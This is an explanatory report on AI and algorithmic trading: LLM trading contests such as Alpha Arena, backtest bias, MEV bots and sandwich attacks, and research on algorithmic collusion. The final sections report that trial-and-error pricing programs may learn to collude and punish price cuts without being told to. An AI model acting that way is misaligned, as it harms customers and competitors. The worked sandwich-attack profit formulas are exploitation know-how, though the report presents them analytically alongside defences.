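The agent-run funds of 2024 and 2025 sold a token to the public and gave an agent a treasury to trade with. The first prominent one was ai16z, which appeared in October 2024 and later took the name Eliza to avoid confusion with the venture firm a16z. Another was Axelrod, on Base. The price of such a token can differ widely from the value of the treasury behind it, so holders can lose money even when the agent trades profitably. For example, an agent that earns 20 per cent on a $100,000 treasury gains $20,000, but if buyers lose interest and the fund's million tokens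 fall from $1 to 50 cents each, holders lose $500,000.

Yu and colleagues studied 11 agent treasuries on the Solana blockchain and their 925,323 token holders up to November 2025. The treasuries had more than $30 million in paper gains, while the holders had together lost $191.7 million. The top 1 per cent of wallets took $1.81 billion, or 81.4 per cent of all holders' gains. On average the tokens had fallen 93 per cent from their peaks, and some were still worth more than 10,000 times the treasury behind them. Yu and Sui work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investor, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses. The treasuries' gains are weak evidence of trading skill, because a treasury can also gain by holding tokens during a boom. The developers of ElizaOS, the software behind ai16z, told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

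Marino and Juels also mention the Olas network, whose agents bet on prediction markets, where a token pays a fixed sum if an event happens. These bets would be a cleaner test because promoting a token cannot change whether the event occurs.

### How a learned system decides on a trade

The oldest approach is to predict. The designer collects past examples, each of which pairs what a trader could have known at the time with the return over the next hour. If x₁ is the last hour's return and x₂ the change in trading volume, a simple model is

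predicted return = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Training picks the weights w that minimise the squared errors on past examples. A neural network uses a more flexible formula and may have millions of weights. A separate rule then turns forecasts into orders. If each trade costs 0.055 per cent, buying and then selling costs 0.11 per cent, so the system should ignore a forecast gain of 0.08 per cent even if its forecasts are right on average.

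Reinforcement learning skips the forecast and learns what to do by trial and error. At each step the program observes a state, such as recent prices and its own holdings, and takes an action, such as buying, selling or holding. It then receives a reward, usually the change in the account's value after fees. In a common method called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

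Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets how fast estimates change, and δ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program values "buy" in some state at $2. It buys, earns $5, and reaches a state whose best action it values at $1. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 1 − 2), or $2.39. After many such corrections, the program picks the action with the highest estimate.

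A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions that look bad, because it may have misjudged them. Those experiments cost money in a live market, so designers usually train the program on historical prices. But historical prices do not react to its orders, so a strategy that does well in training may fail once its own purchases push the price up. Rival traders in a live market also react, and if they are learning programs too, they may learn to collude.

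A language-model agent can trade without any market training because its prompt can include recent prices, headlines and the state of the account. The designer still makes many choices, including how often to prompt the model, what information to give it and how much it may borrow.

Machine-learning forecasts are much older than these agents. Liz Martin, who heads Coinbase's institutional business, told Ang that algorithmic traders "have been using machine learning forever". Language models made it easier to use text in forecasts. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) presents a portfolio of American shares from 2022 to 2024 that used a language model to forecast price movements from news headlines. The portfolio buys some shares and bets against others, so rises and falls in the whole market largely cancel out. Lopez-Lira concludes that the models are good at this kind of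 forecasting, and plots the results with and without trading costs because small gains on frequent trades are sensitive to those costs. But this evidence comes from past data on shares, and a researcher set the portfolio rules. An agent that manages an account must also decide how much to stake and when to close a position.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known test of whole agents with real money is Alpha Arena, a contest that the American start-up Nof1 launched in October 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design of the first season. Six language models each received $10,000 and traded perpetual futures on six well-known cryptocurrencies for 17 days. They traded on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange. A perpetual future is a contract that follows a coin's price and never expires. A trader can use it to bet on a rise (going long) or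 a fall (going short), and only has to deposit part of the position's value. Leverage is the position's value divided by this deposit, so $1,000 at 10 times leverage controls a $10,000 position.

Every two to three minutes, Nof1's program sent each model the same kind of prompt, with prices, volumes, standard technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. The model could buy, go short, hold or close a position, and it had to give a confidence score and an exit plan for each trade. People could not intervene, and the models paid real fees.

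In one trade on 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an account worth $10,259, bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. It set an automatic exit at $111,000 and another at $106,361 in case the price fell. The program prompted the model 443 times over almost 16 hours, and it held each time until bitcoin reached the target. Bitcoin rose 2.8 per cent, and the trade made about $1,840 before fees, or 18 per cent of the account. If bitcoin had first fallen 1.5 per cent, the model would have lost about $1,030.

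Reports of the final results differ. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gave balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. A year later, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gave percentages that match those balances for the top two models but not for the other four.

| Model | Return from ForkLog's balances | Return in Sina |
|---|---|---|
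| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42.0% | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −45.6% | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | −58.7% | −62.7% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a 63 per cent loss for GPT-5, which supports Sina's figure for that model. In both sets of figures, two models made money and the group lost between 28 and 30 per cent overall.

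The models traded very differently. Sina counts 43 trades for Qwen over the season and 238 for Gemini. Nof1 found that Claude rarely went short and that Qwen took the largest positions. Qwen also reported the highest confidence, but across Nof1's trial runs, confidence had no visible connection with results. Small changes to the prompt had a large effect, so the results depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and labelled them as such, but several models still read them in the opposite order and mistook a rising market for a falling one, or the reverse. Using two terms for the same cash balance left some models unable to decide.

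Nof1 ran Season 1.5 for two weeks in late 2025, with eight models trading tokens that tracked American technology shares. Each model played four competitions at once, with $10,000 in each. One competition had no special rules, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' rankings, and one let them use as much leverage as they liked. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the combined $320,000 shrank by about a third. In the competition with visible rankings, Grok 4.20 did best and made 158 trades, while Qwen, the previous winner, made 1,418. Sina puts Grok's return there at 34.6 per cent. Azhang says in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* that Grok made money in all four competitions, with an average return of 12 per cent.

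Sina reported in late November 2026 that Season 2 had not started. Nof1 plans to use that season to test its own models, with web search and more time to reason, and to add simple strategies such as buying and holding for comparison. The company also plans to sell software that lets the public build trading agents, so it would gain from a good result. Azhang told Business Standard, when discussing the bad results, that giving a language model money and "just having it go" is "not a thing yet".

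### Other live tests

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such arenas. Business Standard reports that he found at least one profitable model in every arena, but the median model made money in only two. Researchers have also run their own tests, mostly by paper trading, in which the agent places simulated orders at live prices.

Strong language models do not reliably trade well. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested agents for 50 days in stock and prediction markets, and found that success in one did not carry over to the other. High scores on LMArena, a ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, did not predict good returns either. Yu and colleagues report that most agents in StockBench, a four-month test by Chen and colleagues, failed to beat buying and holding the shares of the Dow Jones index.

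The software around a model may matter more than the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs, each with several underlying models, on live crypto and share prices. Changing the design altered the results more than changing the model did. Barton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they gave several leading models 416 situations from their own records and found no statistically clear difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

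Their second fleet provides the longest record of such agents' trading. From June to August 2026, customers of DX Research Group set up agents to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, mostly in simulated accounts of $10,000. The company compared them with 1,961 human retail traders on the same exchange. Over four days in August, 41 per cent of the agents' completed trades made money, against 50 per cent for the humans. Over a week, 15 per cent of agent accounts were in profit, against 53 per cent of human ones. Four days is a short period, and a falling market would have hurt the agents more, because 78 per cent of their new positions were bets on a rise, against 60 per cent for the humans. The company also took its human sample from the exchange's leaderboard, which may exclude people who lost everything and left. But the fleet's results over seven weeks were also poor, with a cumulative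 loss of $217,000.

Much of the loss came from how the agents sized and closed their positions. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed trades into six groups by how volatile the contract's price had been. The median leverage was exactly 5 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved almost six times as much as in the calmest. Liquidation, mostly simulated by the company's own software, ended 0.7 per cent of positions in the calmest group and 4.3 per cent in the most volatile. Of all positions, 43 per cent were at least 3 per cent in profit at some point within a day, but almost half of those ended in a loss. Some prompts told the agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, and the agents did so but took positions of the same size as before. The leverage followed a risk setting that the customer had chosen, and Barton and colleagues conclude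 that limits have to be built into the software that places the orders.

Tests of newer models do little to change this conclusion. *LiveMACE* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares on paper for 30 days in April and May 2026. It scored four skills as well as returns, and a different model came first in each skill: GPT in using tools, Grok in using its memory, Gemini in obeying rules and DeepSeek in cooperating with other agents. The ranking by tool use also differed from the ranking by return. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents traded options, which are contracts whose value can jump or vanish with a small move in a share price. Typical returns were negative in every task.

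Results look better on narrower tasks. Doug Clinton, whose firm Intelligent Alpha runs a fund that uses language models, told Business Standard that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. He also said that new models tend to improve on old ones. Clinton has a commercial interest in these claims, and traders can't profit from a correct earnings forecast if the share price already reflects it. Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a hedge fund, with private research and faster execution. That is plausible but hasn't been tested publicly.

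### Why backtests flatter a language model

The usual way to test a trading strategy is a backtest, which runs it on historical prices and adds up the profits it would have made. Backtests are unreliable for language models because the training data may include what happened next. For example, a model from 2026 tested on March 2020 doesn't need to forecast the pandemic crash, because its training data includes many articles about it. Finance researchers call this look-ahead bias. It is hard to remove because the model can't forget its training data, and hardly anyone outside the developer knows exactly what that data contained.

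The simplest check is to compare an agent's returns before and after the date its model's training data ends. *Profit Mirage*, a paper Sury describes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, made this comparison. Backtests on older data showed very high returns, sometimes thousands of per cent. After the cutoff, the best agents lost at least half their performance, and many had returns that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A change in the market could explain some of that drop, but it would not usually coincide with the end of a model's training data.

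Another way to test whether a model is remembering past events is to disguise the companies' names. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran agents through three periods in the American stock market (a rally, a long decline and a crash), once with the real names and once with disguised ones. If a model does better when it can recognise the companies, it is probably remembering. Wang also withheld each headline from the agents until after the minute it was published. Many backtests match news to prices by date alone, so an agent can trade in the morning on news that came out that afternoon. Under these conditions, the agents bought the shares with the most favourable news, but they earned just as much without the headlines.

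Costs are easier to handle, but testers often leave them out. In Nof1's early trials, fees decided most of the results because the models kept taking gains smaller than the cost of the trade. Fees also add up with frequent trading. If each trade in Season 1.5 had been as large as the starting balance and had cost 0.055 per cent, the rate Barton and colleagues use, Grok's 158 trades would have cost 8.7 per cent of that balance and Qwen's 1,418 trades 78 per cent. In DX Research Group's first fleet, where each swap cost 2.3 per cent, an agent that traded its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it even if prices had never moved. The median vault did lose about half its balance, and only 16 per cent of vaults made a profit.

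Some strategies lose money even without fees. The second DX fleet lost $217,000 and would still have lost $148,000 if trading had been free. The results would probably have been worse in real trading, because the DX paper-trading software assumed that orders never moved the price, left out the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other, and kept positions open about twice as long as the real exchange would have before liquidating them.

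### Could the winner have been lucky?

Live trading prevents a model from relying on its memory of past prices, but a live test can't be rerun under the same market conditions. To judge whether Qwen's 22.3 per cent gain in Season 1 came from skill, we need to know how much an unskilled trader could have gained by chance.

Barton and colleagues give a usable figure for hourly volatility, meaning the standard deviation of a contract's hourly returns. In the second-calmest of their six groups it was 0.492 per cent. The coins in Season 1 were large and heavily traded, so a fairly calm group seems a reasonable stand-in, though the figure comes from the summer of 2026. If each hour's return is independent of the last, random variation grows with the square root of time. Seventeen days have 408 hours, so for a trader who always holds a position equal to the account, the standard deviation is

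0.492% × √408 ≈ 9.9%

Roughly one in three unskilled traders with a position twice the size of their account would finish more than 20 per cent up or down before fees. A position that size is modest for this contest, given that Claude's bitcoin trade alone was six and a half times its account.

Qwen's winning return of 22.3 per cent is close to what the best of six traders would be expected to earn by luck alone. If six unskilled traders had returns drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, the best return would on average be 1.27 standard deviations above zero, or about 25 per cent here. The chance that at least one of them would gain 22.3 per cent or more is about 57 per cent.

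This calculation leaves out fees, which lower every result, and the results were less independent because the models sometimes held similar positions. A second estimate, based on the actual results, includes the fees. Those results averaged a loss of 28 to 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 34 points. The best of six draws from a bell curve with that average and spread would gain roughly 15 per cent on average, so a best result of 22.3 per cent is again unremarkable. Six results with so much spread also cannot firmly establish that the models lose money on average. The evidence for that comes from the later contests, Moran's count and the DX fleets.

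Grok's four wins out of four in Season 1.5 look more impressive, though they may amount to a single result. If the six profitable accounts had been spread at random among the 32, the chance that one of the eight models would have four of them was about 1 in 300. But Grok traded the same few shares during the same two weeks in all four competitions, and may have made much the same bets in each. If so, the contest had eight independent results instead of 32, and one model would have come first even if none of them had any skill.

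An agent's results depend partly on the model's own randomness. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts its random choices, ended 5.2 points apart on average. If results follow a bell curve, this randomness alone gives a single run a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With one run each, two different models would have to finish about 13 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant, and this doesn't account for luck in which market they faced.

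A good return can also come from taking more market risk. Analysts separate the two by fitting an equation such as

agent's return = α + β × market's return + random error

Beta (β) measures how strongly the account moves with the market, and alpha (α) is the rest of its return. If the market rises 10 per cent, an agent with a beta of 1.5 gains 15 per cent from the market's movement alone, and it loses 15 per cent if the market falls by 10. Wang's version of the equation allows for several kinds of market risk and also compares each decision with random picks from the same industry on the same day. Wang attributes the agents' returns to beta. The agents did follow instructions well. A single rule about holding cash cut one agent's share in stocks by 30 percentage points, which suggests that an owner can at least control how much risk such an agent takes.

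Longer contests would help, but only slowly. At the hourly volatility used above, returns on a position equal to the account have a standard deviation of 46 per cent a year. If an agent could earn 20 points a year more than chance, it would take about 21 years for its average return to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for evidence. Subtracting the market's movement reduces the noise. If the remaining returns had a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year, four years would be enough. Running many agents at once adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all trade in the same market.

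Public contests include only the agents that people are willing to show, and someone with a profitable agent has little reason to enter. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a post on an investing blog, calls the public results so far "indistinguishable from random" but argues that success would stay hidden. Business Standard quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, making the same argument on the grounds that trading profits are worth more than extra followers on X.

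## How do automated traders profit from the order of blockchain transactions?

Unlike the models in Alpha Arena, which had to predict prices, some automated traders profit with little or no forecasting by getting a transaction into the right place in a block. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Researchers can measure much of this profit from the ledger, so they know more about these traders than about most hedge funds.

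### Who sees a trade and who orders it

Anyone can watch Ethereum's pending transactions, because the network's computers pass them on to each other. A pending swap shows the pool, the amount and the slippage limit, so anyone with a copy of the ledger can calculate how it will change the price.

Whoever assembles a block chooses the order of its transactions, except that transactions from the same account must stay in numbered order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this freedom as the basic source of extractable value. Bots pay for a good position with a high tip or a direct payment. Front-running means placing a transaction ahead of one the bot knows is coming, and back-running means placing it just after.

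### Arbitrage and liquidation

Arbitrage is usually a back-run. In the background section's example, a trader paid 100,000 USDC into a pool, leaving it with 952.38 ETH at a price of 2,205 USDC per ETH. If a second pool still has 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a bot can buy 23.81 ETH there for 48,780 USDC and sell it to the first pool for 51,220. This brings both pools to the same price and earns the bot 2,439 USDC before fees. Both trades fit into one transaction, so a bot that arrives too late loses only the gas fee, and a flash loan can supply the money.

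If the cheaper ether is on an ordinary exchange such as Binance, the bot cannot combine the trades into a single transaction. The price may move after the bot completes one trade and before it completes the other, so it needs capital and some prediction of where prices are heading.

Bots also compete to liquidate loans. In the earlier loan example, once ether falls to $1,500, a bot can repay 6,000 USDC of the debt and receive 4.2 ETH, worth $6,300. It can sell the ether in the same transaction and keep up to $300, less fees. The contract rewards the first bot to repay, and the loan becomes eligible for liquidation only when the oracle's new price reaches the blockchain, so the best position for a bot's transaction is directly after the oracle's update. These bots keep lenders solvent, although a wave of forced sales can push prices down further.

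### The sandwich trade

A sandwich attack combines a front-run with a back-run, at the expense of the trader whose order falls between them. For example, suppose the pool again holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and charges no fees, and a bot sees a pending order to buy ether with 100,000 USDC.

| Step | Trader pays | Trader gets | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys | 50,000 USDC | 24.39 ETH | 975.61 ETH, 2,050,000 USDC |
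| Victim buys | 100,000 USDC | 45.38 ETH | 930.23 ETH, 2,150,000 USDC |
| Attacker sells | 24.39 ETH | 54,932 USDC | 954.62 ETH, 2,095,068 USDC |

The attacker makes about 4,932 USDC. Without the attack the victim would have received 47.62 ETH, so they lose 2.24 ETH, worth about $4,480 at the outside price. The remaining $450 or so comes from profit an arbitrageur would have made by correcting the pool's price afterwards. Uniswap's 0.30 per cent fee would reduce the attacker's profit to about 4,600 USDC.

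A slippage limit of 1 per cent would have stopped this attack. The victim's order would have required at least 47.14 ETH, so the contract would have cancelled it rather than deliver only 45.38. The attacker could then only have sold the ether back for the 50,000 USDC it cost, and would have lost the fees and gas.

But a smaller attack fits within the same limit. When the attacker has finished, the only ether missing from the pool is the amount b that the victim received, so the pool must hold k / (x − b) USDC. The attacker takes the rest of what came in:

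attacker's profit = y + a − k / (x − b)

Here x and y are the pool's original reserves of ETH and USDC, and a is the victim's payment. Putting the lowest b that the victim will accept into the formula gives the most an attacker can take. With a 1 per cent slippage limit, that is about 1,050 USDC, from a first purchase of roughly 10,300 USDC. A limit of 0.1 per cent reduces it to about 105 USDC, and one of 5 per cent raises it to about 5,240 USDC. However, a very tight limit makes the trade fail whenever the price moves for reasons unrelated to an attack. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also model the attacker's profit in terms of the victim's trade size, the depth of the pool and the slippage limit in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*.

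### Flash Boys 2.0

*Flash Boys 2.0* by Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) is the founding study of these bots. It introduced the term MEV, then short for "miner extractable value", when miners did the job that validators do now. Daian and colleagues ran up to six modified Ethereum computers for nine months to record bids that never reached the ledger.

Researchers found that bots competed in what they called priority gas auctions. To outbid a rival, a bot resent its transaction with the same sequence number (nonce) and a higher gas price, and miners preferred the better-paid version. In one auction in November 2018, two bots competed for 0.79 ETH of revenue (about $267) after someone offered to buy a token at ten times its market price, apparently by mistake. Together the bots sent 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winning transaction paid 134 gwei per unit of gas, or about $5 in total.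 The losing transaction also entered the block but failed, and its owner still paid about $1.50.

Losing bots pay too, so a bot can have reason to bid more than the prize is worth to avoid paying for nothing. Yet most of the bots Daian and colleagues watched came to raise their bids by only 12.5 per cent, the smallest increase that common software would forward, or slightly more. In their model, two bots can profitably take turns making minimum raises if each threatens to bid away the whole profit when the other breaks the pattern. Daian and colleagues do not claim that the real bots cooperated perfectly. The winner kept a median of 65 per cent of the revenue, although many of these opportunities had only one bidder.

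Bots earned an estimated revenue of more than $6 million from simple arbitrage. This is a lower bound, because the estimate covers only some exchanges and counts only transactions that left the bot with more of every token it traded.

Daian and colleagues also argued that ordering profits could threaten the blockchain itself. The block reward, then 3 ETH, was meant to encourage miners to extend the latest block. But one block contained an arbitrage trade with revenue of 101.6 ETH, which gave miners good reason to replace that block with a rival version and take the trade themselves. In a "time-bandit attack", miners would rewrite older blocks too. If $1 million of a token traded at $1 in one day and the price later rose to $3, miners who rewrote that day's blocks could make themselves the buyer in every trade and gain $2 million. Renting enough computing power for a day would have cost about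 $1.78 million at the time.

That calculation no longer applies, because Ethereum replaced mining with validators' deposits in September 2022, which made finalised blocks far more expensive to reverse. The latest blocks are less secure, and Ethereum still discards some of them, usually because they arrived late. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) examined 9,297 discarded blocks and found 2,875 private trades that became public when their blocks were discarded and were then hit by sandwich attacks. They could not tell whether anyone had caused a block to be discarded in order to exploit the trades in it.

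### Builders and private channels

Daian and colleagues expected sealed bids to replace open auctions once validators knew their turns in advance, and this largely happened. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current arrangement. Searchers, the people and firms who run the bots, send ordered bundles of transactions to specialised block builders, who assemble whole blocks and bid to have them used. A relay passes the highest bid to the validator, who signs the block before seeing its contents. By December 2025, this system produced over 92.5 per cent of Ethereum's blocks.

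Block building quickly became concentrated. In late 2022 no builder had more than a fifth of the market, but by September 2024 Titan and Beaverbuild together built 87.7 per cent of blocks. Zhang and colleagues found that 75 streams of transactions that went mostly or entirely to particular builders supplied about 71 per cent of builders' trading-related revenue from September 2023 to August 2025. A new builder needs such streams to win blocks, but searchers prefer to send them to builders that already win. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the design leads to concentration. However, their evidence is largely a correlation between builders' market shares and their revenue from exclusive streams, which cannot establish which caused the other.

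Arbitrage with outside markets is concentrated too. It supplied 23 per cent of builders' trading-related revenue, and two contracts paid 56 per cent of that share.

Ordinary traders can also avoid the public queue by sending their transactions to builders through a private channel. According to Heimbach and colleagues, the share of Ethereum swaps that appeared in the public queue fell from 60 per cent in mid-2023 to under 20 per cent in mid-2026. A trader who uses a private channel has to trust everyone who handles the transaction. Many private channels run order-flow auctions, in which searchers see some details of a trade and bid to back-run it, and the trader gets part of the proceeds. If the same trade goes through two auctions, a searcher can match the two feeds and learn more than either was meant to reveal. The records of at least one auction included 62.7 per cent of the victims in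 private sandwich attempts on Ethereum. The auctions are therefore a plausible source of the leaks, but the attackers may have learned of the trades elsewhere.

Sealed hardware might reduce the need for trust. Allen and colleagues report that building nearly half of Ethereum's blocks now involves trusted computing.

Exchanges that use batch auctions, such as CoW Swap, collect orders for a short time and fill those for the same pair of tokens at one price, so arriving just before another buyer brings no advantage. Specialist firms compete to fill the batch. If they have to buy from a public pool to do so, that purchase can be sandwiched.

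### What sandwich attackers earn now

Heimbach and colleagues counted sandwich attacks on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026, focusing on trades that were supposed to have some protection. To exclude ordinary two-way trading, they kept only bots that made at least 100 such attacks and profited from most of them.

| Where | Sandwiches | Bots | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, public queue | 1.79 million | 195 | No total; median about $10 each |
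| Ethereum, private channels | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | None |

One operator seems to control all seven bots that attacked private trades on Ethereum. The Solana total depends heavily on the definition of a sandwich bot. Heimbach and colleagues required sandwiches to make up at least a quarter of a bot's swaps. Raising that threshold to half would reduce the total to 18.0 million, and lowering it to a tenth would increase the total to 34.9 million.

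Solana has no public queue and sends transactions only to the next few validators. In early 2024, some validators were sharing trades through a service run by Jito, and Jito then closed the service. Large investors later withdrew support from validators linked to attacks. Bots moved from placing their trades beside the victim's to spreading them over several blocks, and still carried out about 20,000 sandwich attacks a day. The victims are now concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up 41.4 per cent of victims in the second quarter of 2025, even though nearly all of these victims' transactions carried a marker meant to prevent front-running. The marker works only within Jito's bundles, and most of the attacks seem to have happened outside them.

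Base and Arbitrum are rollups, networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. Each has a single operator that orders transactions and keeps the queue private. Gogol and colleagues found that most apparent sandwich attacks on such networks were false positives and that the median attack lost money, which is consistent with the tiny total for Base.

Competition also determines who keeps the money. Some of the private trades exposed by discarded blocks later reappeared in the public queue, where many bots could see them. The median attack on those trades made one cent after fees. When a trade had appeared only in the discarded block, few bots noticed it, and the median profit was $37. A newcomer with only public information should therefore expect to earn very little.

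### Copying bots and the traps laid for them

Some bots copy other traders' transactions instead of finding their own opportunities. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (2021) describes how such a bot can work. The bot takes a pending transaction, replaces the address that receives the money with its own, and simulates the copy on its own computer. If the copy makes a profit, the bot sends it with a higher fee so that it goes before the original. The bot can do this without analyzing why the original was profitable.

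*The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presents a more capable tool that can also copy the contracts a transaction relies on. The paper estimates that the tool could have made $148.96 million on Ethereum in the year to July 2022. Nobody is known to have earned that sum, and competition from other copying bots would have reduced it.

Bots that copy transactions also affect honest people. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) describes people who needed to call a contract function that anyone could call. They assumed that bots would copy the call if it entered the public queue, so they sent it directly to a mining company, SparkPool, and trusted the company to act honestly.

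A bot that copies anything profitable is easy to bait. *Why Trick Me* (2023) describes the simplest trap, a token that people can buy but not sell. Some of these tokens allow sales at first and block them only after enough people have bought in, so a successful test sale does not guarantee that later sales will work. Other scammers attack the contract where a bot keeps its money. When the bot trades what looks like an ordinary token, the token's code calls functions in the bot's contract that move its funds. The code can be written to do this only when the transaction comes from the targeted account, so the token may look harmless to anyone else who tests it. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) identified 104 attacks of this general type, which cost searchers about $2.76 million. American prosecutors have charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with baiting sandwich bots and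 taking about $25 million.

Specialists built these bots to exploit other people's trades, and the bots simulated transactions before sending them. An AI agent that relies on the same simulations has the same weakness, and may also accept a token's name and description as evidence that the token is genuine.

### What could learning add?

Machine learning adds little to arbitrage within one block, because traders can calculate the best trade size exactly from the pool's formula and check the profit by simulation. *Frontrunner Jones* describes front-running bots as technically unsophisticated, and Qin and colleagues' tool works by analysing programs rather than by training on market data.

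Learning helps more when a searcher has to guess something hidden, such as a rival's sealed bid, the size of a trade from partial details, or the price on Binance a second from now. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues built for their research hints at what is possible. They trained it on contracts they had labelled by hand, using nine measures such as the number of swaps per transaction. It was 92 per cent accurate at identifying which unseen contracts arbitraged against outside markets. But it had months of records for each contract, and recognising a past strategy is easier than predicting a competitor's next move.

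Heimbach and colleagues identify bots by their addresses and trades. A sandwich attack looks the same on the ledger whether a formula or a trained model chose its size, so counts of bots cannot show how much they already use machine learning.

A language model is badly suited to this race. Nof1 prompted its models every two to three minutes, and Ethereum produces 10 to 15 blocks in that time. The bots of 2018 sent several bids a second. A model could still help by writing or revising a fast bot between trades, but its owner would compete with specialists who have better connections and private access to trades.

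### Why a slow agent is easy prey

If an agent takes a minute to decide, its prices are out of date by the time it trades. Its owner may set a wide slippage limit to keep its orders from failing. In the pool example, an attacker could make over 4,000 USDC more with a 5 per cent limit than with a 1 per cent limit. Alqithami warns that agents should treat the public queue as hostile.

An agent that trades on a regular schedule may be sandwiched even if it hides its orders. Heimbach and colleagues found three wallets on Base that spent similar amounts of ether on a different token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot sandwiched them, apparently without seeing any of the orders in advance. In one round it bought a token for 0.000688 ETH, a wallet spent 0.0758 ETH on the same token in the next block, and the bot sold two blocks later for 0.000726 ETH, a gain of 5.5 per cent. Two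 other bots on Base also attacked wallets with regular trading patterns, but they matched their victims' fees so closely that they may have seen some of the orders in advance.

There is no evidence that language models ran those wallets, and the bot that predicted the two-minute trades made only $206 before fees from 239 attacks. But an agent that runs on a fixed schedule, with similar instructions and a similar budget each time, can produce the same kind of predictable pattern. To make attacks harder, its owner can vary the timing and size of trades, set each slippage limit from a fresh price, and send trades through a private channel. Heimbach and colleagues doubt that traders can consistently avoid patterns, since every completed trade stays on the public ledger for others to study.

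## Can trading algorithms learn to collude without being told to?

In 2018, Daian and colleagues observed Ethereum bots that came to outbid each other by little more than the minimum, which kept down the cost of winning. People wrote those bots and could adjust their bidding rules. Programs that learn by trial and error might learn similar restraint without anyone programming it, and economists have looked for this in simulated markets.

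### What counts as collusion

In economics, competitors collude when they keep earning more than competition would allow because each expects the others to punish it if it competes. Suppose two shops charge $10 for an item that would cost $7 if they competed. A shop that cuts its price to $9 attracts extra customers, but if the other shop would respond with a price war that costs the first more than it gained, neither has a reason to cut. Both shops might also charge $10 because neither has noticed that a lower price would earn it more. That is a mistake rather than collusion, and a better competitor could profit from it.

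Competition law mostly targets agreements, so investigators look for messages and meetings. The programs in the simulations exchange no messages, but researchers can test for collusion without evidence of intent by changing one program's price and watching how the other reacts.

To measure the result, researchers use a profit index:

profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

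The index is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. If two sellers together earn 140, but would earn 100 under competition and 150 under a single owner, the index is 40/50, or 0.8. A high index does not prove collusion, since it may come from mistakes. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports high profits in simulated power markets both with and without further signs of collusion.

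### Sellers that punish price cuts

The standard experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two programs sold similar products to simulated customers, who bought less of a product as its price rose. Each program used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier, to choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its state consisted only of the two programs' prices in the previous period, and its action was its own next price.

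The state includes the rival's last price, so the program can learn to charge one price after the rival has cooperated and another after the rival has undercut it. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 possible responses, each program had 3,375 values to learn. Each update changes only one value, so if the program stops trying a price, its estimate for that price stays the same even if it is wrong.

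The programs chose prices at random at first and did so less often over time. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, a program picked a random price about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent of the time after a million. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

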